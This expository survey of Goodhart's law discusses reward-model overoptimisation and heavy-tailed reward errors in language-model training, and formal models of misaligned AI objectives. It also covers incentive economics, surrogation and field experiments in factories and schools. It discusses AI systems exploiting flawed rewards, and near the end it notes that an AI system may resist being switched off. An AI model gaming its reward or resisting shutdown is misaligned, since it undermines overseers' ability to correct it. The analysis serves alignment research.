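Kwa and colleagues study a similar problem in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts what people would prefer. The reward is the metric, and the real usefulness of the answers is the goal. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers also penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which compares how likely the old and new versions are to give each answer.

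Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about selection above a threshold, both assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a little misleading because the goal ends up no worse on average than it was without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit.

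Kwa and colleagues also prove that penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour does not solve the problem when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the model behaves as before, except that once in 10,000 answers it writes something to which the reward model mistakenly gives a million points. The average reward goes up by 100 points, but the answers are no more useful. If errors that large were common enough to begin with, the model has barely drifted, so the penalty is tiny. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary penalty would more likely move the model a long way from its original behaviour, and that usefulness might then improve.

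The method of optimisation also matters. Instead of training a model further, developers can have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for a class of reward distributions that includes some with heavy tails but excludes power laws.

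Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot with Starling alone. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The highest reward they found, about 2.2 compared with an ordinary reward of about 0.3, was far too small to cause the problem.

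This is reassuring about those two models, but the evidence is limited. The researchers measured the reward, which is usefulness plus error, because nobody can observe the error separately. They could also search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the rarest errors are the ones that matter. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of this kind can easily mislead. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses a much larger set of measurements, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. It finds that the tails of the reward scores are critical to how often the top-scoring answer is correct, and that the chance of the sample containing a correct answer does not explain it.

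In earlier experiments, usefulness declined when developers optimised a reward model too hard, which should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably not independent, because answers that earn undeserved reward may also have features that people dislike. They allow that the reward models in those experiments may instead have had heavier tails than the ones they measured. If they are right about independence, the theorem for light-tailed, independent errors does not apply to reward models.

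### Why harm is hard to build into a model

In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth tries to build a model in which optimising something close to the goal is worse than not optimising at all, and finds this "surprisingly non-trivial". Adding noise to the goal does not produce such a model, for much the same reason that an error independent of the goal does not push the expected result below the baseline.

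Wentworth returns to the Soviet nail factory. The value of its output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails, but the planners reward only the number. A factory that starts with a randomly chosen mould may well be making giant, useless nails, in which case a smaller mould would improve both their number and their size. Pursuing the number does harm only once the factory has made all the improvements that have no downside. It can then make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker, a position economists call Pareto-optimal. Wentworth expects most real organisations to be close to this position, because people readily agree to changes that have no downside. Even then, making more nails may at first increase the value of the output, if the factory had been making too few nails of too high a quality.

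A reader of the essay suggested a simpler version, which a reply then refined. The goal is x + y, the metric is x alone, and a limit on resources (the subject of the next section) keeps x² + y² at or below 2. Suppose an organisation starts with x = 0.5 and y = 1, which makes the goal 1.5. It can raise x to 1 without changing y, and the goal then reaches its maximum of 2. After that, it can raise x only by cutting y. When x is as high as possible, y is 0 and the goal is about 1.41, which is lower than at the start. An organisation that started with x and y both at zero would reach the same final position but be better off than before. Whether the goal ends up below its baseline can therefore depend entirely on its value before the target was set.

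In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system that pursues a fixed and slightly wrong objective does worse than the baseline, a system that acts without any information. Under the same conditions, a less capable system can still do good. They also note that most known examples of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign.

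### One result, several names

The papers use different terms for the same result. With a bounded goal and an independent power-law discrepancy, the expected goal rises and then falls back to the average of the pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, while Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic. It is not strong by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, because the goal never approaches its lowest possible value.

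Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and sort the outcomes into four cases. Independent normal errors fall into their benign case, the exponential plateau into the weak case, and the construction with unlimited harm into the strong case. In the fourth case there is no Goodhart's law, because the metric and the goal stay correlated among the top options, as they do when the goal has the heavier tail. Definitions of a "strong Goodhart's law" differ, so a proof of one may show only that excessive selection wastes effort.

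*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong law is "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems, because human preferences are too complicated to write down. This leaves the discrepancy many ways to grow and makes it impossible to know its tail in advance. Maier and colleagues infer that developers need to limit how far they optimise. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy. A heavy tail alone, with independent errors, would only return a system to its baseline. The loss of control that worries Maier and colleagues would also require something like errors that favour bad outcomes or a system that changes its surroundings.

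### When people respond to the threshold

All the selection models hold the options fixed while the threshold moves, which is reasonable if the options are, for example, answers that a computer has already generated. But people usually find out what the threshold is and change what they do. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) notes that Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique are both warnings about this. The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in people's past behaviour may not hold after a policy changes, because people adapt to the new policy.

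In the example with 100 candidates, keeping everyone who scored 6 or more raised the average goal from 3.6 to 4.9. Suppose the employer announces that threshold a year in advance. If the 45 weak candidates improve until they are as good as the strong ones, all 100 candidates pass, with an average goal of 5.4. If they give up their real work to learn the gamers' tricks, all 100 still pass, but the average is 2.7. The metric and threshold are the same in both cases, and the employer could not have predicted from the original table of scores which would happen.

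## Models of effort moved away from what is not measured

Economists use principal-agent models to predict how people will respond to a reward. In these models, a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do something but cannot observe all of the agent's work. In most early models the agent had a single task, so a reward could only make the agent work harder at it. A reward can divert effort from something valuable only if the agent has at least two tasks.

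### Two tasks, one of them measurable

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model with several tasks. One of their examples was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach the basic skills that the tests cover. With two tasks, the model works like this:

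1. A teacher divides her effort between basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The school's goal is B(t₁, t₂), which rises with both.
2. Effort has a personal cost to her, C(t₁, t₂), such as tiredness or lost free time. The two tasks share this cost, so the more she does of one, the more an extra hour of the other costs her.
3. The test picks up only basic skills. The school pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of t₁.
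4. She works on each task until a little more of it would cost her as much as it pays. For basic skills, that point comes at a cost of α. For higher-order thinking, which pays nothing extra, it comes at a cost of zero.

When the school introduces the bonus, the teacher puts more effort into basic skills. Her last hour on higher-order thinking used to be no burden, but now it comes on top of a longer day, so she cuts back until the last hour is no longer a burden. This can happen even if she is neither greedy nor dishonest.

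The size of the effect depends on two features of the cost. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of a further hour on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of a further hour on higher-order thinking rises as she does more of it. Each extra unit of t₁ then lowers t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂. If a further hour on each task adds B₁ and B₂ to the goal, every unit of basic skills that the bonus brings about changes the goal by

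B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

If this is negative, the bonus makes the goal worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best bonus may then be below zero, so the school would benefit from discouraging a task it values.

A bonus for basic skills can also lead the teacher to do more work on both basic skills and higher-order thinking. This happens if C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, perhaps because pupils who read fluently can follow a longer argument.

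This result depends on the teacher doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Single-task models usually assume that nobody works unless rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that this assumption doesn't affect the answer when there is one task, but it matters a great deal when there are two. A teacher who would never teach higher-order thinking unless the school paid for it has no such teaching to give up, so a bonus for basic skills can only help. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people enjoy work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it. The strong claim is therefore more plausible for jobs in which people already do a lot of unmeasured work out of goodwill. The model also treats that goodwill as fixed, and the loss would be larger if the bonus weakened it.

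### When a fixed wage is best

In an extreme version of the model, the agent cares only about total effort, not about how to divide it between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a home. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without any care.

Suppose the builder is content to work eight hours a day. On a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides those hours between speed and care, so he does as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so he puts all his effort into speed and the job becomes worthless. The fixed wage is therefore the best contract, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

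This is a fall below the baseline, but it depends on the very strong assumption that the builder is indifferent between the two tasks. Under that assumption, a bonus of one dollar drives out as much care as a bonus of a thousand. A builder with some pride in his work would probably move his effort more gradually, and a small bonus might then do little harm. In a related case with a more general cost function, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best bonus was smaller for an employee than for an independent contractor, but not necessarily zero.

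Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to how firms pay people. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. Their explanation is that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason not to neglect it to raise this month's sales, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus would have no such reason.

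In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) predicts that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in jobs where people could easily shift their effort to whatever is rewarded. The absence of such pay suggests that employers expect this shift to be harmful, but does not show how much damage the pay would have done. It also makes the strong claim harder to test, because if employers avoid the most harmful targets, the ones they do use will tend to be fairly safe, and a study of those will understate the danger.

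Redesigning jobs can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. One teacher could then earn a bonus for basic skills while a colleague taught higher-order thinking on a fixed wage. This works only if the two kinds of teaching can be separated, which is doubtful when a teacher uses one story to teach both spelling and argument.

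### Hours diverted and hours added

A bonus can lead people to move hours from one task to another, to work more hours, or both. Suppose that the goal is a × b, where a and b are a teacher's weekly hours on two tasks and the school measures only a. Without a bonus, she spends five hours on each. The table gives three ways she might respond to a bonus for a:

| Response | Hours on a | Hours on b | Goal (a × b) |
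|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Moves four hours from b to a | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Adds four hours to a | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Moves two hours and adds two | 9 | 3 | 27 |

The school sees nine hours spent on *a* in all three cases, but the goal falls by almost two-thirds in one and nearly doubles in another. The teacher who moves two hours to *a* and adds two more cuts her unmeasured work by 40%, yet the goal is slightly higher than before.

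The example also depends on multiplying a by b, which makes each task useless without the other. If the goal were a + b, moving four hours between tasks would leave it at 10, and adding four hours would raise it to 14. Even with multiplication, shifting hours to the measured task can help if the teacher was neglecting it. A teacher who spends two hours on a and eight on b produces 16, and a bonus that leads her to split her hours evenly raises this to 25.

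Her response can also change with the size of the bonus. With a small bonus, she might add two hours to a, for a goal of 7 × 5 = 35. With a large one, she might spend eleven hours on a and only two on b, for a goal of 22, which is below both the peak and the baseline of 25.

### Rewards that point away from the goal

Effort can also be misdirected within a single task. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines contracts that pay the agent for something other than the principal's objective. These contracts generally don't produce the best possible effort, even when the agent is risk-neutral, and how well they work depends on how the performance measure relates to the objective.

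In Baker's model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent's effort is worth more in some circumstances than in others, but the principal cannot tell the circumstances apart. For example, a nurse paid for each patient seen would hurry with every patient, including those who would benefit greatly from another ten minutes. An employer who understands this will offer weaker incentives. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) presents a later multitask model that describes performance measures by their distortion and risk, and shows how each affects a measure's value in a contract.

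A distorted reward doesn't always make the goal worse, though. Suppose an hour on task a adds 1 to the goal and an hour on task b adds 3, while the employer pays 3 for a and 1 for b. The agent will do too much of a and too little of b, but if the tasks don't compete for the same hours, the agent will do more of both than with no reward, and the goal will rise. If the tasks are also equally tiring, and we draw the goal and the reward as arrows with one axis for each task, the goal falls only when the arrows are more than a right angle apart. A call centre that pays its staff for short calls may be in that position, because they can earn more by helping callers less. Baker's result that contracts fall short of the best outcome is therefore weaker than the strong claim, which also requires tasks that compete for effort or a metric that improves when something valuable gets worse.

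### What happens to features the metric leaves out

People get tired and have preferences of their own, which limits how far they will go for a bonus. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system without such limits. The model describes the world as a list of features that people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The designer specifies only some of the features, and the system maximises a metric built from those alone.

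Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every feature the metric leaves out will be at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the metric includes. This would increase the metric, so the system could not yet have reached the highest possible value.

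Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the metric includes only revenue and engagement quality, with equal weights, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

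Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the system with a lot of diversity and well-being. The total rises at first, levels off, and ends below where it started, whichever two features they include in the metric.

They call the theorem unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a case in which the final state is ideal. Suppose the goal is x + 2y, resources limit x + y to at most 5, and the metric is y. Maximising y reduces x to zero, which also maximises the goal. A proof of harm therefore needs a further condition on how much the omitted features matter.

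### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition called compactness, which requires that for any level of the goal, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that are either infeasible or worse than that level. This happens, for example, if each feature becomes steadily less valuable relative to the resources it requires and a few technical assumptions hold.

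They prove that compactness holds if and only if every incomplete metric can do unlimited harm when optimised. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, the goal eventually falls to or below any given level.

Neth tests the condition on a world with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The goal, x + y, is highest at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. The metric is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Maximising it reduces y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25, so the goal also ends at about 4.25.

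As in the example from Wentworth's reader, whether this is an improvement depends on the starting point. The table assumes that the optimiser first raises x without touching y, until it has used up the spare resources, and only then begins to cut y:

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Goal when spare resources run out | 6.58 | 6 |
| Goal when x is as high as possible | 4.25 | 4.25 |

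Starting from (3, 3), the goal falls below its baseline. Starting from (2, 2), it falls from its peak but still ends higher than it began. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee harm. The damage is limited because y cannot go below zero. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to about 4.32, and the goal would end at about −5.7.

Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it rules out any goal that has a worst possible value. Suppose one converts x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness then fails, because the goal can never go below 0. But the best state stays the same, and maximising x still ends in the same corner. Whether people are worse off than at the start should not depend on the scale used to express the goal.

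### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the metric then can't produce a best state, because it reduces all omitted features to their minimum. Minimal Balance holds in the example from either starting point, because the best state has a y of about 3.32. But maximising the metric can still improve the goal a lot without reaching the best state.

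Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then implies that maximising the metric will eventually push the goal below its starting value, the baseline. In the example, the goal reaches at most 4.25 when y is zero. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

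The logic is sound, but Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The theorem shows that the omitted features will fall as low as they can, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. Neth defends the assumption by arguing that the world is already "at least somewhat well-rounded". For instance, an academic department that rewards only the number of publications probably publishes some significant papers today. If their significance fell to the minimum, no number of extra papers would make up for it.

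That seems right for a reasonably good department. It seems much less likely for a school where pupils learn very little of anything, which may be closer to (2, 2). Actual Balance is a claim about the situation before anyone sets a target, so it has to be checked case by case.

Neth also measures the size of the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the state produced by maximising the metric is than the best state, about 2.4 in the example. It is worth giving up as much as that to learn how to pursue the goal directly. Actual proxy loss is how much worse the final state is than the starting point. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

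### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem describes the long run and doesn't show how quickly the omitted features decline. Neth acknowledges this, quoting John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the harm arrives. Still, a decline that takes fifty years to appear matters little to a school that changes its tests every five years.

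The theorem also assumes that the optimiser takes every available trade-off until the metric can go no higher. In Neth's example, which starts from (3, 3), x can rise to 4 and y can fall to 2 before the goal drops below its original value of 6. The first four-fifths of the possible increase in x therefore does no net harm. A teacher with a moderate bonus may never reach the last fifth, where all the net harm occurs, but a system that searches much harder than people do is more likely to reach it.

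A further assumption is that reducing a feature the metric omits always frees resources for the features it includes. Moving an hour from music to arithmetic may do this, but if a school cut spending on lunches to pay for tutoring, hungry pupils might well do worse on the tests. In that case, anyone maximising test scores has a reason to keep the pupils fed, even if the metric leaves out their health. This resembles the case of the teacher for whom work on one task makes the other easier.

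The model also leaves out outside events. Its starting point serves as the baseline only because the optimiser causes every change. In practice, other people and events also affect the omitted features and may keep them above their minimum. Neth accepts that the optimiser's lack of control could prevent the harm, but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the metric never changes, but organisations often revise theirs. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, science, art and physical education have no weight. Even a crude measure of an omitted subject, such as hours of art lessons, can therefore be valuable. Manheim also suggests reviewing a metric regularly, or using it as a standard to meet instead of a number to maximise. In Neth's example, a standard of 3.5 for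 x would move the optimiser from (3, 3) to (3.5, 3), where the goal is 6.5, without requiring a cut to y.

### Changing the metric or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. One is to forbid the system from changing the features that the metric leaves out. With y held at 3, maximising x would raise the goal to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. They admit that it is difficult to protect these features when there are many of them and nobody has listed them.

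The other repair is to keep changing the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as how much the goal gains when a little more of the available resources goes to that feature. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y is four times as sensitive as x, so the system would switch from pursuing x to pursuing y. They prove that the goal reaches its maximum if both people keep updating the metric to cover the most and least sensitive features and the system leaves all the others unchanged.

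Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature at some point and to know how much each contributes to the goal. People who could do that would have little need for a metric. The proof also relies on compactness, which has the problems already described. Neth still accepts that changing the metric can sometimes prevent harm. Using several metrics at once may also help, though they can all leave out the same unmeasurable feature.

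Stopping early requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling, not by how much. In Neth's version, they pursue their best metric while the goal seems to be improving, then stop and look for a better one when it starts to get worse. An optimiser starting from (2, 2) in Neth's example would stop when the goal is at about 6, instead of letting it slip back to 4.25. Stopping early does not guarantee a gain, because the goal may start to fall at once. The optimiser may also never reach the best state.

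Neth finds early stopping plausible for both public policy and AI, but notes that laws or institutions may keep a target in place after people have noticed the harm, and that an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth thinks preventing such resistance is probably easier than designing the ideal metric for every situation.

Knowing when to stop is also hard, because the damage may appear late and a decline in the goal may have some other cause.

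## Experiments on attention and effort

People often merge effort diversion and surrogation, because both can leave a school with more drill and less discussion.

An experimenter can tell deliberate effort diversion from surrogation by withdrawing the reward, or by penalising pursuit of the metric, and watching whether people stop pursuing it. A teacher who changed her timetable to earn a bonus would return to the old one once the bonus ended, but a head teacher who now mistakes test scores for learning would probably keep drilling pupils for the test.

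### Mistaking the measure for the goal

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term "surrogation" and tested the effect in two experiments on managers' decisions. Companies often turn a strategy into performance measures. For instance, a hotel chain that wants loyal guests may survey them and send each manager the average rating. A manager who surrogates will choose the refurbishment that raises the rating most, even with good reason to think that another would bring more guests back.

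The experiments drew on Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked how loyal the guests are might instead answer with last month's rating. As they had predicted, Choi and colleagues found that managers surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less when it depended on several.

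Managers still favoured the measure after the researchers removed the incentive, and even after the researchers changed the pay so that maximising the measure meant giving up money. Financial self-interest alone therefore cannot explain the tendency.

Deliberate diversion can also turn into surrogation. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that people paid on one measure distorted their decisions to earn more, and that this led them to change their beliefs about how far the measure drove the outcome. They may have changed their beliefs because acting against them was uncomfortable. Letting people explain their decisions in words reduced both the distortion and the surrogation.

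Pay isn't necessary for surrogation. Paul Black and colleagues found that managers surrogated on a measure merely because they received it, even when the researchers said that it mattered no more for their pay than other measures did. One possible reason is that a measure such as a rating may be easier to keep in mind than a goal such as loyalty because it is more concrete. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, phrases about measures produced more activity than phrases about strategy in brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones, although this difference can't show that concreteness causes managers to surrogate.

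In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi and colleagues found that managers surrogated less when they had helped to select the strategy. Only taking part in discussions about it did not seem to have the same effect. A manager who has chosen loyalty over low prices, for example, has had to think about what loyalty is for, and may therefore be less likely to confuse it with a rating.

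This is good evidence that surrogation exists and that pay makes it worse. It is weaker evidence for the strong claim, because most of the experiments compare managers who all have a measure but are paid in different ways. A hotel manager who trusts the guest survey too much may still make better decisions than one who has no survey. Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 managers and found that some executives design their dashboards to produce surrogation, because they want operational staff to concentrate on a few numbers. The staff thought these dashboards improved their performance, though their opinion is not an independent measure of the goal. The executives' reasoning is sensible if the numbers are well chosen.

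Calculated behaviour is also easy to mistake for surrogation. In 2019, Tayler and Michael Harris cited Wells Fargo as an example of surrogation, arguing that its managers had let a sales metric replace the strategy of building long-term relationships. This may be true of some managers, but the senior managers who knowingly tolerated low-quality accounts still knew that opening an account was not the same as gaining a customer.

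### The dispute over specific goals

A goal can narrow attention even when no payment depends on it. In an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, people who were correcting a text with a narrow goal, such as fixing the grammar, left errors outside that goal uncorrected. They may have failed to notice these errors, but people also infer from a narrow instruction what the person in charge wants. Someone who notices a false statement may leave it alone because they think another person will deal with it.

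In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues used such findings in *Goals Gone Wild* to attack the common advice that managers should set specific, difficult goals. They argued that such goals cause systematic harm by making people neglect whatever the goal omits, take excessive risks and cheat. The advice came largely from the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who replied the same year that the critics relied on anecdotes and a selective reading of the research. They attributed the failures to badly chosen or badly managed goals, and said that researchers on goal setting had already described the pitfalls.

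Both sides can be right about their own evidence. An experiment in which a difficult goal makes people solve more puzzles shows that goals work on the task they name, but it can't show whether people neglect other work unless the researchers also measure something the goal left out. When a company sets a sales goal and then collapses, nobody knows how it would have done without the goal. Calling the harmful goals "badly chosen" doesn't settle much unless managers can recognise them in advance. The field experiments described below avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of evidence, though all of them combine the target with a reward.

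### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and adopts that version in their place. For example, somebody buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps.

A manager who surrogates still wants loyal guests but is mistaken about how she is doing. If she learned that ratings were rising while guests stopped coming back, she might well change course. After value capture, the same news could leave her unmoved, because she would want the rating itself.

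Inaccuracy is only part of Nguyen's complaint about the numbers. Institutions need measures that many people can apply in the same way, so the measures tend to omit whatever is particular to one person's life or work. Someone who adopts such a measure as a value, even one from a very good step counter, stops adjusting their values in light of their own experience.

Value capture would also make the strong claim harder to test. If researchers ask a walker whether his exercise is going well, he may check his step count before answering, so his satisfaction will rise with the metric. They would need evidence that doesn't depend on his judgment, such as his blood pressure. Nguyen's account of how somebody could lose a goal altogether is philosophical, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

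### Faster work and more defects

The cleanest evidence of effort diversion comes from five factories in Fujian, China. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran nine sessions there between 2009 and 2012 with 126 workers, who packed alarm devices, attached threads to clock modules and did other simple jobs. The metric was the number of units each worker produced per hour, and the goal was to produce many units without defects.

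The factories already counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the units for quality and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit and trace each defect to a worker. The workers did not know about the inspectors or the experiment.

Each session lasted about three days:

1. On the first day, everybody worked as usual, which gave the researchers a starting level.
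2. On the second, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard.
3. On the third, the two halves swapped.

The bonus was large. In one session, workers with a usual wage of 60 to 65 yuan a day earned an extra 25 yuan on average, and the fastest earned 111. But the target was hard enough that more than a quarter of all the workers never reached it in any hour.

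The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9% over the first day. Without a group that received only the letter, the researchers would have credited that increase to the bonus. Compared with this group, workers with the bonus produced 16.2% more units per hour, but their defect rate was 72.4% higher.

Whether the bonus also made the overall goal worse depends on how common defects were to begin with and how much each one costs. For example, if a worker makes 100 clocks without the bonus and one is defective (an invented rate), the same worker makes about 116 with it, of which two are defective. That is one more bad clock and 15 more good ones, so the factory loses, before paying the bonus, only if a bad clock costs more than 15 good ones are worth. That might be true of an alarm that fails in a fire, but probably not of a badly packed wall clock. If each unit can have only one defect,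 the number of good units falls only when the starting defect rate is above about 16%. Hong and colleagues did not study whether the bonus was profitable. Their experiment demonstrates effort diversion and a loss in one part of the goal, but it doesn't establish the strong claim for the goal as a whole.

The bonus's effect also varied with how the factory normally paid its workers. Among those on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among those already paid for each unit they produced (a piece rate), output rose by only 3.7% and the increase in defects was not statistically significant. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only for workers on a fixed wage.

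This does not mean that piece rates protect quality. In the researchers' model, someone on a piece rate has already traded some care for speed, so a further bonus changes little, and any loss of quality may have happened long before the experiment. However, *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) found that workers on a piece rate produced better work than those on a flat wage, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. The factories also chose their own pay systems, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

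The experiment cannot show whether the loss of quality would last, because each worker had the bonus for only six to eight hours and knew it was temporary. Over a longer period, defects might have become less common as workers got used to the faster pace, or more common as they learned that nobody objected.

### What changes when somebody can see the neglected work

Earlier experiments on pay for output had mostly found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because the workers knew their employer could see the quality of their work and would remember it. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had paid bonuses for quantity on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no trade-off. In a study of a company that fitted car windscreens, workers on a piece rate had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own cost.

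In an experiment, Raj Chetty and colleagues paid referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before. However, their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

So people may protect unrewarded work when somebody who matters to them can see it. This limits how far the Chinese result applies, because many employers notice bad work without measuring it, and a worker who expects to be there next year has a reason to care. It also means that effort diversion will tend to be greatest where it is hardest to detect. Without secret inspectors, Hong and colleagues would have seen only a 16% rise in output.

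### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

The same question arises in schools, where a head teacher can see test results more easily than what pupils understand. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya that the government considered especially in need of help. They chose 50 at random for a programme that a Dutch charity ran in 1998 and 1999. Each year the charity ranked the schools by their pupils' average results in the district exams and rewarded 24 of them, with separate prizes for high scores and for improvement. Every teacher of the upper grades in a winning school received the same prize, such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary.

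The programme's designers gave every absent pupil a very low score, so that schools could not raise their average by keeping weak pupils away from the exam. They also counted only pupils who were enrolled when the programme began, so that schools could not raise it by recruiting better ones.

The metric responded. By the second year, the programme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the comparison schools on the prize formula, about enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 59th percentile. But most of that gain did not come from pupils doing better:

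- An absent pupil counted for about 13 points on average across the seven subjects, while a pupil who sat the exams scored about 38. Each extra pupil in the exam room therefore added about 25 points, or two standard deviations.
- The programme persuaded about seven more pupils in every hundred to sit the exams, which raised the average by about 0.14 standard deviations.
- Higher scores among those who sat them added about 0.08.

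The extra candidates were already enrolled, and the number of pupils dropping out of school did not fall. Teachers had an easy way to raise the metric because of a rule that stopped them from excluding weak pupils.

The charity also set its own free exams, which did not count towards the prizes, to measure learning independently. In the second year these were mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, whereas the district exams were almost all multiple choice. After adjusting for earlier results, Glewwe and colleagues found that the programme schools were 0.14 standard deviations ahead of the control group on the district exams and 0.02 behind on the charity's. The second figure is consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.11. Learning therefore stayed roughly level with the control group, and the evidence rules out a large fall but not a small one. The gap between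 the results on the two exams could also be due to chance, although people often cite this trial as proof of teaching to the test.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Pupils in the programme schools improved more on difficult multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, probably because teachers had told them never to leave a question unanswered. The largest gains were in geography, history and Christian religion, where cramming helps most. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, which teachers held in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays.

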